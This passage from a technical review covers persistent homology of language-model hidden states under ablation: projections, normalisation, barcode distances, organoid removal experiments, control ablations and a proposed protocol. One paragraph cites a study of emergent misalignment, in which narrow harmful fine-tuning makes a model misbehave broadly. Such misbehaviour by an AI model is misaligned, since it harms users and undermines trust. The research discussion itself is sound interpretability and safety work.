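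Removing many random dimensions is also fairly harmless, apart from shrinking the whole cloud. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as used in *A Normalized Bottleneck Distance on Persistence Diagrams and Homology Preservation* (2023), a projection of m points to more than 8 ln(m)/ε² dimensions can preserve all squared distances to within a fraction ε after rescaling. For clouds of 750 points, like those of Malhotra and colleagues, and an error of 20 per cent, about 1,325 dimensions are enough. *Persistent homology for low-complexity models* (2017) shows that such guarantees also hold for persistent homology, and that the required number of dimensions can depend on the complexity of the cloud instead of the number of points. *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* (2025) points out that the guarantees don't extend to plots in one, two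 or three dimensions.

### Which shapes survive a projection

Directional ablation projects the cloud onto the space perpendicular to v, much as a shadow flattens an object along the direction of the light. Two points merge exactly when the line through them, called a secant of the shape, is parallel to v.

Suppose a representation manifold has d dimensions and lies in a space of N dimensions. Projecting it along a direction can create a crossing or crease only if that direction is parallel to a secant (a line through two of its points) or a tangent (a line that touches it at one point and follows its direction there). Choosing two points on the manifold takes 2d numbers, so the secants point in at most a 2d-dimensional family of directions. All possible directions form a family of N − 1 dimensions, so if N − 1 is larger than 2d, almost every direction misses the secants. The lecture notes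 *The Whitney Embedding Theorem* use this argument to prove that a compact manifold remains embedded, without crossings or creases, under projection along almost every direction, provided that at least 2d + 1 dimensions remain. The guarantee therefore requires three remaining dimensions for a ring and five for a surface.

Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke (1991) extend part of this result to sets that aren't smooth, such as a star with several spokes. Almost every map to n dimensions is one-to-one on a compact set if n is more than twice the set's box-counting dimension, a measure of dimension that also works for branching or fractal shapes.

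Experimenters don't choose directions at random, however. A common choice is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, which Deng and colleagues used to build their steering vectors. This is a secant direction by construction. If someone ablates the difference between the Monday and Thursday averages to erase that distinction, the two averages coincide. If the averages lie on a ring that bends through many dimensions, the ablation will usually pinch the ring into a figure of eight, raising β1, the number of independent loops, from 1 to 2.

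Whether a circle remains a loop after an ablation depends more on how many dimensions it spans than on the size of the surrounding space. A flat circle spans only two, so removing any direction in its plane flattens it into a line segment. A ring that bends through many dimensions usually remains a loop after losing one, because the others still keep its points apart.

If v is tilted out of the circle's plane by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, ablating it turns the circle into an ellipse whose width is sin α times its length. At 10 degrees, the ellipse is 0.17 times as wide as it is long. It is still a ring, but a barcode would show the loop only if the points were very close together.

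A curve with two ends can gain a loop in the same way. Consider an idealised timeline on which x runs from −1 to 1:

(sin(πx/2), cos(πx), sin(3πx/2))

The first coordinate increases steadily with x, so the curve never crosses itself. Removing that coordinate leaves (cos(πx), sin(3πx/2)), which maps both x = −2/3 and x = 2/3 to the point (−0.5, 0). The curve between them forms a closed loop about 1.5 units long and 2 units wide. Tilting the removed direction slightly would move the crossing but not eliminate it, because two parts of a curve that cross in a plane still cross after a small movement. In three or more remaining dimensions, a small movement can usually separate the two parts.

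Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the embeddings of historical years follow sine and cosine waves of this form, and that plotting any two principal components against each other gives the corresponding crossed curves. Real timelines contain further waves that may keep the crossing strands apart, so removing only the first component may not produce the loop.

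### Seven days on a flat circle

Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, and store their positions as (cos θ, sin θ). The intact barcode has one loop, from 0.868 to 1.950. Removing the sine coordinate leaves only cos θ:

| Days | Position on the line |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.623 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.223 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.901 |

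Three pairs of days have merged, and points on a line can't form a loop at any scale. Removing the cosine coordinate instead also destroys the loop but keeps all seven days distinct, with the closest two 0.19 apart. The H1 barcode is empty in both cases, even though only the first ablation merged any days.

### Adding a second frequency

A cyclic concept may occupy more than one plane. Karkada and colleagues explain why in terms of word statistics. If the chance of finding two month names near each other depends only on the time between the months, then word-embedding methods that learn from such co-occurrences arrange the months as

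(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

where θ is the month's position in the year. The first pair of coordinates goes once round a circle during the year, the second goes round twice, and so on. They assume that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with time, at a rate set by a parameter σ. For many evenly spaced words, this gives

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

The ratio a₂/a₁ then lies between 0.5 and 1, so the second frequency is not negligible. The theory describes simple word embeddings, but its predictions also matched the representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the theory to other symmetries and recovers these waves when the symmetry is cyclic.

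The two coordinates in each pair have equal amplitude, so principal component analysis does not favor one axis of their plane over another. Ablating a single component of the pair therefore removes a more or less arbitrary direction in that plane.

Now give the seven days a first frequency of amplitude 1 and a second of amplitude 0.5. For two days k steps apart, the squared distance is

d² = 4 sin²(πk/7) + sin²(2πk/7)

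The distances are 1.168 between neighbours, 1.843 at two steps apart and 1.998 at three. The following table shows what different ablations do to the loop.

| Removed | H1 bars | Longest lifetime | Largest death-to-birth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.168 to 1.998 | 0.83 | 1.71 |
| Second-frequency plane | 0.868 to 1.950 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| sin θ only | 0.951 to 1.152 and 1.035 to 1.188 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
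| First-frequency plane | 0.434 to 0.975 | 0.54 | 2.25 |

Removing the second-frequency plane makes the loop last longer, even though it shrinks every distance. The second frequency had pushed neighbouring days apart, which delayed the loop's birth, but had added little to the distance between days on opposite sides. An experimenter who saw only the barcode might think the ablation had strengthened the model's weekday circle.

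Removing sin θ alone replaces the long bar with two short ones. Opposite points on the full curve have the same second-frequency coordinates, because doubling the angle turns half a circle into a full turn. They differ only in the first-frequency plane, so every direction in this plane is a secant joining a pair of opposite points. Removing any one of these directions makes the curve cross itself, although almost no random projection from four dimensions to three would. The result is a figure of eight, whose two lobes produce the two short bars. The seven days don't include exact opposites, but the distance between Wednesday and Saturday falls from 1.998 to 0.434. A third frequency would keep the crossing strands 2a₃ apart, so the effect would be weaker in a representation with a strong third frequency.

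Removing the whole first-frequency plane leaves a single loop again. The new circle has radius 0.5 and runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, so days three steps apart in the calendar are now neighbours. The ablation has removed the only circle in calendar order, but someone who counts loops might conclude that it had missed the weekday circle, because there is one loop before and one after.

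The summaries also change in opposite directions. The longest lifetime falls from 0.83 to 0.54, so the loop seems weaker, but the death-to-birth ratio rises from 1.71 to 2.25, so it seems clearer. Both are correct because the new loop is smaller, but its neighbouring points are closer together relative to its size than those on the original curve.

This ablation also shows how loose the stability limit can be. The largest change in any distance is 1.998 − 0.434 = 1.564, but the bottleneck distance between the two H1 diagrams is only about 0.41. The best matching discards the bars for both the old loop and the new one, because moving one bar onto the other would require a larger shift.

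### Normalisation

Transformers usually normalise each hidden state before passing it to an attention or feed-forward layer. In its simplest form, normalisation divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. This is nonlinear, so a result about distances in the residual stream may not hold for the vectors that the next layer receives.

Removing a large component that all states share can make small differences between them much more prominent after normalisation, and clusters that previously looked like one may separate. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 2 apart both before and after removing the first coordinate. Scaled to length 1, they are only 0.20 apart before the ablation, because both point in nearly the same direction, but 2 apart afterwards.

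Normalisation can also magnify noise. In *How high is 'high'?*, Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) model each data point as a signal plus random noise. If all signals have squared length S and the noise has total variance E, the noise multiplies the cosine similarity between two different points by about S/(S + E). With S = 9 and E = 1, two points with identical signals have a similarity of about 0.9. If an ablation removes eight ninths of the squared signal and hardly any noise, the similarity falls to about 0.5. A loop may then vanish from the normalised cloud because the noise is relatively larger, even though the ablation removed no part of the loop.

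Zero and mean ablation also stop being equivalent once the points are normalised. For example, a ring of radius 1 centred at (3, 0, 2) might have the same third coordinate at every point. Mean ablation of that coordinate changes nothing, while zero ablation lowers the ring into a plane through the origin. Normalisation then turns the lowered ring into a 39-degree arc, which has no loop, and cosine distance would lose the loop too. The mean-ablated ring is still a ring after normalisation. If the mean along v isn't zero, mean ablation puts the cloud in a hyperplane that misses the origin. A line through the origin can meet that hyperplane at most once, so normalisation can't merge any of the cloud's points.

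Layer normalisation, a common variant, first subtracts the average of a state's coordinates from each coordinate. This subtraction is a directional ablation along the vector whose coordinates are all equal. Ablating this direction just before the normalisation has no effect on the layer that follows, because the normalisation would have removed the direction anyway.

### Later layers

Later layers can stretch distances, so clusters that merged at one scale may separate again. They can also bend an open curve until its ends meet. However, they can't recover a distinction that the ablation has removed completely. If two inputs have identical hidden states at every token position after the ablation, everything the network computes from those states will also be identical.

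Removing sin θ from the flat weekday circle makes Tuesday and Sunday coincide, and later layers can separate them only with information from elsewhere, such as other tokens. Removing cos θ keeps the seven days at different positions on the line, so a feed-forward network could in principle read off each position and rebuild the original circle. This would require the small gaps between positions to remain larger than the scatter of hidden states within each day.

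A continuous ring can't be recovered from its projection onto a line, because flattening always folds the ring in two and every interior position on the line corresponds to two places on the ring. Whether a network can repair a flattened circle therefore depends partly on whether the circle consists of separate states or a continuum. Gupta and colleagues' evidence for seven separate weekday states suggests that repair is possible for weekdays, but a trained network may not have learned to do it.

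An early ablation can thus destroy a loop at one layer without preventing a loop from forming at a later one. Qwen 3.5-2B kept writing Chinese when Srivastav removed the language direction at an early layer. This might be because later layers rebuilt the lost information, or because the model held a second copy of it elsewhere.

### Removing points instead of coordinates

Ablation keeps every point and changes the distances between them. Deleting prompts removes points that may have connected the others, but leaves the distances between the remaining points unchanged.

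If we leave Sunday out of the flat weekday circle, Saturday and Monday are 1.564 apart, so the loop appears at that scale instead of 0.868. It still dies at 1.950, so its lifetime falls from 1.08 to 0.39. If we leave out Saturday as well, the gap between Friday and Monday is 1.950. At that scale every remaining day is joined to every other, so there is no loop. The barcode has lost its only H1 bar even though the model's hidden states haven't changed. Deleting points can also create a hole, for instance if they come from the middle of a disc.

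Sansford and colleagues give a bound that separates the two effects. The bottleneck distance between the measured diagram and that of the underlying manifold is at most

2 × (largest gap in the sample + Gromov–Hausdorff distance between measured and true points)

Here the largest gap is the greatest distance from any point on the manifold to its nearest sampled point. Deleting prompts can increase this gap, whereas an ablation changes the distances in the second term.

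An experimenter may accidentally do both at once. Suppose someone ablates a head and then keeps only the prompts that the model still answers correctly. If most of the failures involve Saturday and Sunday, the loop may disappear because the weekend is missing from the second cloud. Restricting the original cloud to the same prompts would reveal this, because its loop would disappear too.

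## How is the change after an ablation measured, and what must it be compared with?

To measure the change after an ablation, the experimenter compares the barcodes from before and after it, either by subtracting summary numbers, such as the number of loops, or by computing a distance between the barcodes. Almost any intervention changes a barcode a little, so the experimenter also needs to compare the result with the change that an irrelevant ablation would have caused.

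### Distances between persistence diagrams

A persistence diagram shows each bar as a point (b, d), where b is its birth and d its death. To compare two diagrams, we match the points of one with the points of the other. Moving (b, d) to (b′, d′) costs max(|b − b′|, |d − d′|), the larger of the two shifts. A point can also go without a partner. It then moves to the diagonal, where birth equals death, at a cost of half its lifetime. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs in a matching, the two standard distances are

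bottleneck distance = min (max c_i)

Wasserstein distance of order p = min (Σ c_i^p)^(1/p)

where the minimum runs over all matchings. Some programs use the straight-line length of each shift instead, which gives slightly different numbers.

In one example, the seven weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 with a second frequency of amplitude 0.5. The intact barcode has one loop, with a bar from 1.168 to 1.998. Removing the second-frequency plane changes the bar to 0.868 to 1.950. Matching the two bars gives 0.300, the larger of the shifts in birth (0.300) and death (0.048). Matching each bar to the diagonal instead would give 0.415 for the old bar and 0.541 for the new one. Matching the bars to each other gives the smaller value, so both distances are 0.300.

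Removing sin θ alone leaves two short bars. The old bar is more than 0.8 away from either of them, so the best matching sends all three bars to the diagonal, over distances of 0.415, 0.101 and 0.076. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these, 0.415, and the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is their sum, 0.592.

The bottleneck distance measures only the largest change, while the Wasserstein distance combines all changes, including noise. Suppose an ablation only adds 200 accidental loops, each with a lifetime of 0.02. The bottleneck distance is 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 2.0 for order 1 and 0.14 for order 2. A large Wasserstein distance can therefore come from one destroyed loop or from many negligible changes. The stability bound applies to the bottleneck distance, not the Wasserstein distance, and limits it to the largest change in any pairwise distance.

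### Whether the same loop survived

Neither distance identifies the inputs that form a loop. If an ablation destroys one loop and creates another with the same birth and death, both distances are zero.

Directional ablation can only shrink distances, so every edge and triangle among the original points at a given scale also exists among the ablated ones. This lets us follow a loop directly. We take the loop from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday in the original complex and check, at each scale, whether triangles in the ablated complex fill it. The table gives the result for the weekdays alongside the usual summaries.

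| Removed | Bottleneck distance | Wasserstein distance, order 1 | Most loops at one scale | Total persistence, H1 | Entropy, H1 | Calendar loop open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.168 to 1.998 |
| Second-frequency plane | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.168 to 1.950 |
| sin θ only | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1.168 to 1.188 |
| First-frequency plane | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | never |

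Only the last column shows that the calendar loop survives the first ablation, barely survives the second and disappears in the third. The number of loops and the entropy are the same before and after the third ablation. Total persistence falls most in the second, although the third does more damage to the calendar loop. The bottleneck distance is the same for the second and third ablations, because in each case it is determined by the old bar, which is left unmatched.

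Ablating an attention head can also increase distances, so the original complex may not fit inside the ablated one. *Cycle registration* solves this by comparing two spaces X and Y through a third space Z that contains both. In *Cycle Registration in Persistent Homology with Applications in Topological Bootstrap* (2021), Reani and Bobrowski match a loop in X with a loop in Y if the two become the same unfilled loop in Z. They extend this to whole bars, though some bars may have no match. For two point clouds in the same space, Z can be the complex built on the points of both. *Fast Topological Signal Identification and Persistent Cohomological Cycle Matching* (2022) describes a faster way to compute the matches with a version of Ripser.

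Combining the points is risky after an ablation because zero ablation can shift the entire cloud far along the removed direction. The old and new rings would then be too far apart in Z to match, even if their shape had not changed. Since each input has one hidden state before the ablation and one after, we can avoid this by giving each pair of inputs the smaller of its two distances. The complex built from these smaller distances contains both the before and after complexes, so it can serve as Z. Another option is zigzag persistence, which can follow holes through complexes that both gain and lose simplices.

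### A removal experiment on brain organoids

*Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (Bodnia, Basart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much loops depend on particular points. The team analysed 18 electrical recordings from human and mouse brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures of brain tissue. Each recording has 25 to 197 units. A unit is a series of electrical spikes that the sorting software attributes to one neuron.

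They calculated a correlation C between 0 and 1 for each pair of neurons from how much their smoothed spike trains overlapped, and used 1 − C as the distance. Each point is a neuron, and neurons that fire together are close. To count loops, they replaced the scale with the edge density, the fraction of all pairs joined so far. The integrated β1 is the sum, over all loops, of the density at which a loop disappears minus the density at which it appears.

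Integrated β1 depends only on the order of the distances, so enlarging a point cloud doesn't change it. But it can't identify a loop. For the seven weekdays, it is 0.67 before any ablation and stays at 0.67 after removing either the second-frequency plane or the first-frequency plane, even though the latter removal destroys the calendar loop.

The researchers first compared each recording with 100 shuffled versions. The shuffling preserved each unit's spike count and the total spike count in each millisecond, but changed which units fired together. Integrated β1 was significantly higher in the real data than in the shuffled data for 14 of the 18 recordings.

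They then deleted 10 per cent of the units in three ways, with 100 random draws for each:

- Random removal took units from the entire recording.
- Targeted removal took them from the units that supported the loops, which made up 14 to 44 per cent of the total.
- Matched removal took units that didn't support any loop but had nearly the same total correlation with other units as those in the targeted draw.

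They identified the supporting units from Ripser's description of each loop. This description is a set of edges that cuts across the loop, so any path around the hole must use at least one of them. The cut isn't unique, and another program might have led to somewhat different units.

The median recording retained 94 per cent of its integrated β1 after random removal and 71 per cent after targeted removal. The bottleneck distance between the original and new H1 diagrams was larger under targeted removal in all 14 recordings with enough loops to test. The median ratio of the distance under targeted removal to the distance under random removal was 1.54, and the median ratio to the distance under matched removal was 2.53. In one recording, the targeted and matched distances were about equal, with a ratio of 1.07.

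The ratio against matched removal is higher than the ratio against random removal because random removal also deletes some of the supporting units, while matched removal deletes none. The matched comparison is still important because supporting units were more strongly connected than the others, with a median ratio of 1.23. Without it, the effect could be the result of deleting any well-connected units.

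Targeted removal sometimes increased the number of loops. Suppose six units form a ring and a seventh, the hub, is connected to all of them. The hub forms a filled triangle with each neighbouring pair, and these six triangles fill the ring. Deleting the hub removes the triangles and opens a loop. The deletion may also break an existing loop that passed through the hub. Because the number of loops can stay the same or rise even when a loop is broken, Bodnia and colleagues relied on the bottleneck distance to measure disruption.

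A targeted removal test can't replace a null model, because deleting the units that support a loop can break it whether the loop reflects organised activity or chance. In two of the 14 recordings in the removal test, integrated β1 was not significantly higher than in the shuffled versions, yet their ratios against random removal were 1.55 and 1.53, about the same as the median.

Deleting a unit from the organoid data also differs from ablating a unit in a language model. An organoid unit is a point in the cloud, whereas a language model's unit is a coordinate of every hidden state, so the closest equivalent to the organoid experiment is deleting prompts. Bodnia and colleagues also removed units from the recordings, not the living tissue, so the removal could not change the activity of the remaining neurons, but an ablation in a language model can change the activations in later layers. The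 experimental design still carries over, with equal-sized removals, repeated draws and a control that matches the targets in an obvious property.

### Comparing a language model with itself

Studies of fine-tuning also compare barcodes of one language model before and after a change. Malhotra and colleagues trained four models towards three objectives: helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of the two. They computed barcodes separately for three types of prompt, so each cloud contained 250 of the 750 prompts. Each of the 64 subsamples contained 160 points, and two subsamples shared about 102 points on average. Treating the subsamples as independent made the results look far more significant than they were, so the researchers averaged across subsamples first.

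One study measured how quickly the topology changed during training by taking the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. Most of the change occurred early in training. As a control, the study recalculated the distances after randomly permuting the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective, the first third of training accounted for a larger share of the change in the real order than in the permuted orders.

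A second permutation test examined whether the three objectives changed the topology differently. This requires repeated training runs, because with one run per objective, exchanging the labels leaves the statistic unchanged. The team trained three of the models three times per objective, which gave nine runs per model and

9! / (3!)³ = 1,680

ways to divide them into three groups of three. During the early burst of change, they found no difference between the objectives, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998. They did report differences at the end of training, but the repeated runs covered only the early period. The later differences are therefore less certain.

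Taking more subsamples of the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of one ablation's effect in one model, but it doesn't show whether another ablation or model would give the same result.

For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues drew random clouds from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Such a cloud has no built-in loops, but its barcode contained about 238. Its H0 entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models.

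A cloud of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, so its H0 entropy can't exceed ln 159 ≈ 5.07. Random points in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so their bars are nearly equal in length and the entropy is close to this maximum. An H0 entropy near 5.07 is therefore not evidence of structure. Similarly, a drop from 238 loops to 200 after an ablation doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost 38 meaningful loops.

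This Gaussian cloud is a fairly weak null model, because hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others. A stricter null model would have the same covariance as the real cloud.

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked three simple geometric measures: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. All three changed during the early burst and then returned to baseline, while the Wasserstein distance remained elevated. In Gemma-3-1B, the movement of the centre and the variance had settled by about step 35. The researchers conclude that persistent homology detects changes that these measures miss.

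This is probably true, but the difference may partly come from how the measures combine small changes. If the points keep moving slightly in random directions, their movements mostly cancel out in the centre and the variance, but not in the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the size of every bar's shift. A control that moves each point randomly by the same amount would show how much of the remaining distance this explains.

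### Separating size from shape

Total persistence grows in proportion to the size of the cloud. This matters for ablation because directional ablation shrinks distances at the site, and later layers may shrink or enlarge the whole cloud.

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, examined this problem in networks trained on data with some incorrect labels. They calculated total persistence in H1 from the original hidden states and after several kinds of rescaling:

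| Rescaling | Effect on the cloud |
|---|---|
| Divide each hidden state by its length | keeps only directions from the origin |
| Use cosine distance | keeps only angles |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | stretches some coordinates more than others |
| Centre the cloud and divide by its root-mean-square distance from the centre | changes only its size |

The last option is safest for an ablation because it preserves the shape exactly. If the ablation squashed the cloud along certain coordinates, dividing by standard deviations could partly undo that effect.

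In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier after selecting a quarter or half of the images and giving them random labels. They then compared 300 images with wrong labels and 300 with correct labels inside the same trained network. After 50 passes through the data, the images with wrong labels had higher persistence:

| Summary | Wrong ÷ correct, a quarter selected | Wrong ÷ correct, half selected |
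|---|---|---|
| Total persistence, H1 | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Total persistence in H1 ÷ that in H0 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Total persistence in H1 ÷ diameter of the cloud | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

Enlarging a cloud uniformly changes only the first row. The number of loops stays the same because it counts only bars longer than one per cent of the longest. Since the other three ratios are also above 1, size can't explain the whole difference. But when the researchers subtracted the persistence of Gaussian clouds with the same mean and covariance as each class of images, the remaining persistence did not differ detectably between wrong and correct labels. The images with wrong labels may therefore have more loops only because they are spread out differently within each class.

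Rescaling can also reverse the direction of a result. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues compared two methods of assigning wrong labels. The first method gave lower total persistence than the second in all eight training runs, both after 10 passes through the data and after 25. With cosine distance, the first method gave higher persistence in seven of the eight runs after 10 passes and in all eight after 25. The first method also changed about 1.8 times as many labels, so we can't tell from this experiment which property of the labels caused the difference.

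A simpler measurement than persistence may work better. When Sun and colleagues used the hidden states to estimate the proportion of wrong labels, the average length of the vectors explained 93.6 per cent of the variation, on average across five combinations of network and dataset. Raw persistence explained 90.8 per cent, and persistence after scaling each vector to length 1 explained only 60.6 per cent. Much of the information in raw persistence therefore probably came from the size of the cloud. In an ablation study, the experimenter should report how the cloud's size and spread changed before attributing a difference to topology.

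Total persistence can also fall while the longest lifetime grows, for example if many small loops disappear and one large loop becomes clearer. In small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, Sun and colleagues found that total persistence fell in ten of twelve runs when the networks began to generalise, whereas Tang and colleagues found that the longest loop lifetime grew. The two teams also used different point clouds, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

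### Choosing the control ablations

The usual control for removing a direction is to remove a random one, but a random direction carries so little of the cloud's variance that the comparison nearly always favours the targeted one. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Removing a unit vector v lowers the total variance by

s = vᵀΣv

and the average squared distance between two points by 2s. An ablation that removes more variance will usually change the barcode more, whatever the direction represents.

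*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) shows how much fitted and random directions can differ in the variance they carry. Across five representations, a direction fitted to labelled scores carried 1.63 to 4.82 per cent of the variance, while random directions carried between 0.049 and 0.259 per cent on average. None of the 500 random directions carried as much as the fitted one in any of the representations. Drawing more random directions would not correct this mismatch, because they all remove too little variance.

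The problem remains when a control removes the same number of dimensions, or has the same rank. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies why a model that learns harmful behavior in one narrow area also begins to misbehave in others. The researchers removed a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers throughout fine-tuning. The rate of broad misbehavior fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but it was 27.5 per cent when they instead removed a random subspace of the same rank.

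The paper acknowledges that this control has limits. A random four-dimensional subspace carries only about 0.08 per cent of a 5,120-dimensional hidden state's squared length, and the targeted subspace carried much more. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of the targeted subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily. The control also used only one random subspace. Its three training runs show how much results vary between runs, but not how much they vary between random subspaces.

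*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds of random direction, which preserve different properties of the target:

| Kind | Construction | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | a random vector from a Gaussian distribution, scaled to length 1 | length only |
| Principal-component | a random combination of the top eight principal components, scaled to length 1 | the subspace with the most variance |
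| Sign-randomised | (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where d_i is the difference within the ith pair of examples and ε_i is randomly 1 or −1 | the examples and the method of constructing the direction |

A sign-randomised direction is a suitable control when the target direction is the average difference between two groups, but it may still point partly the same way as the target. If it does, ablating the control also removes part of the target, which makes the target's effect look less distinctive than it is. Experimenters should therefore report the cosine similarity between each control and the target.

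None of the three kinds matches the removed variance exactly, but a mixture can. Choose a random unit vector p from the leading principal components and another, q, from the remaining ones. Let s_p and s_q be the variances along them. If the target's variance s lies between s_q and s_p, then the direction

v = cos φ · p + sin φ · q, with cos²φ = (s − s_q) / (s_p − s_q)

removes exactly s. For a target that removes 3 per cent of the variance, with 8 per cent along p and 0.05 per cent along q, cos²φ is about 0.37. Repeating this with new vectors gives as many controls as needed. For a subspace, one has to match the sum of the variances along its perpendicular directions.

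Ablating attention heads requires a different control. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one and measured the effect on a copying task. Huang used half of the examples to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. Huang then compared their average effect with that of 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Matching by layer also matters for topology, because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network.

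Ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. No control set had as large an effect. But ablating the selected heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task. Their extra effect on copying was not significantly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repetition (p = 0.274). The heads were therefore important, but not clearly specific to copying.

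### A protocol for language models

An experiment on the topology of a language model before and after an ablation could combine these controls as follows.

1. Use the same text for both clouds, and record the same tokens at the same layers. The ablated model should read a fixed text instead of writing its own. When researchers ablated a direction in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), none of the model's answers stayed identical, so clouds built from the answers would have differed in their text as well. Keep every prompt in both clouds, including those that the ablated model gets wrong.

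2. Check that the ablation removes the intended component. A transformer combines the outputs of its heads through a matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found an existing program that set part of the result to zero after this step, which removed a mixture of all heads. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. For directional ablation, it is enough to check that h′·v is zero to within rounding error.

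3. Choose the direction or heads, the loop, the layer, the distance and the summary using one half of the prompts, and measure the change on the other half. Otherwise, the experimenter may pick the ablation that happened to disturb the barcode most in that particular sample.

4. Repeat the measurement with at least 100 control ablations, matched in rank and removed variance, or in number and layer for heads. If k of B controls change the barcode at least as much as the target does, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 19 controls it can't be lower than 0.05, and with 100 it can be as low as 0.01.

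5. Use identical subsamples for the intact, targeted and control clouds, and average over them before comparing ablations. Compute the bottleneck distance both for the original clouds and after dividing each by its root-mean-square distance from the centre. Then check whether the original loop is still open. With five layers, 64 subsamples, and 101 ablations, this takes about 32,000 barcodes. At the 0.058 seconds that Sun and colleagues needed for 300 points, they would take about half an hour, not counting the time to run the model.

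6. Report the movement of the centre, the total variance and the average distance between points for the same clouds. Also generate Gaussian clouds with the covariance of the real hidden states, once before and once after the ablation. If their barcodes change as much as the real ones, the change in covariance is a sufficient explanation.

7. Measure the model's behavior under every ablation, including the controls. Accuracy alone can hide an effect. GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's arithmetic problems and 99.5 per cent of the copying examples. On arithmetic, an ablation could not lower its accuracy any further, and on copying, it could make the model less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can still vary in both cases.

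The behavioral test should include text unrelated to the concept under study. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured next-token prediction loss, which rises when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The researchers took a 20-dimensional subspace that carries information about position and removed it from the heads that write into it. The loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0011 when they removed a random subspace of the same rank and 0.0003 when they removed the original subspace from other heads in the same layer. The increase was much larger for tokens inside numbers (0.028) than for punctuation (0.002).

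## What have ablation experiments found?

A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no study that recomputes the persistence diagrams of a language model's hidden states after a targeted ablation. In the closest experiments, researchers measured how an intervention changed a model's behavior, in some cases after describing a shape in the intact model.

| What the researchers changed | Shape or topology measured | Measured after the change |
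|---|---|---|
| The subspace for counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A curve, found with principal components | Prediction loss and line breaks |
| Whole layers, chosen by how long loops last from layer to layer | Barcodes of the intact model | Accuracy on three benchmarks |
| One or ten directions in looped transformers | None | Whether correct answers survive |
| Decoded directions and attention links in small bracket models | None | Accuracy |
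| The most connected 1 per cent of neurons in a layer | A graph of correlated neurons | Accuracy on one benchmark |
| Hidden states, by adding a vector built from H0 clusters | Barcodes of the intact model | Behavior |

### A curve that counts characters

Emails, source code and scanned books often break lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to know how many characters are already on the current line, although it reads tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a team at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's hidden states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150.

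The 150 averages follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three principal components. Six components account for 95 per cent of the variance. A linear fit to the hidden states after layer 1 still explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, so a linear fit can predict the count accurately even when the states follow a curve.

The model uses this curve to compute the remaining space. Some attention heads rotate it to line up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Each of these heads responds most strongly within a certain range of remaining space, and several heads together give a precise estimate.

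Zero-ablating the top principal components of these averages at one early layer had a large effect on the prediction loss only before line breaks. This is good evidence that line breaking depends on this subspace. The control removed random subspaces of the same rank, but these probably carried much less variance.

Removing all six components leaves 5 per cent of the variance of the averages, so their typical distance from the centre falls to √0.05, or about 22 per cent, of its original value. But the Betti numbers might not change. The counts run from 1 to 150 without returning to the start, so the intact curve should have one piece and no loops, and the same may be true of whatever remains. An experimenter who looked only at Betti numbers could then miss an ablation that stopped the model from breaking lines correctly.

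In a finer experiment, the team moved the hidden state along the curve instead of removing the curve. The prompt ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the next word was "aluminum", which doesn't fit. They replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

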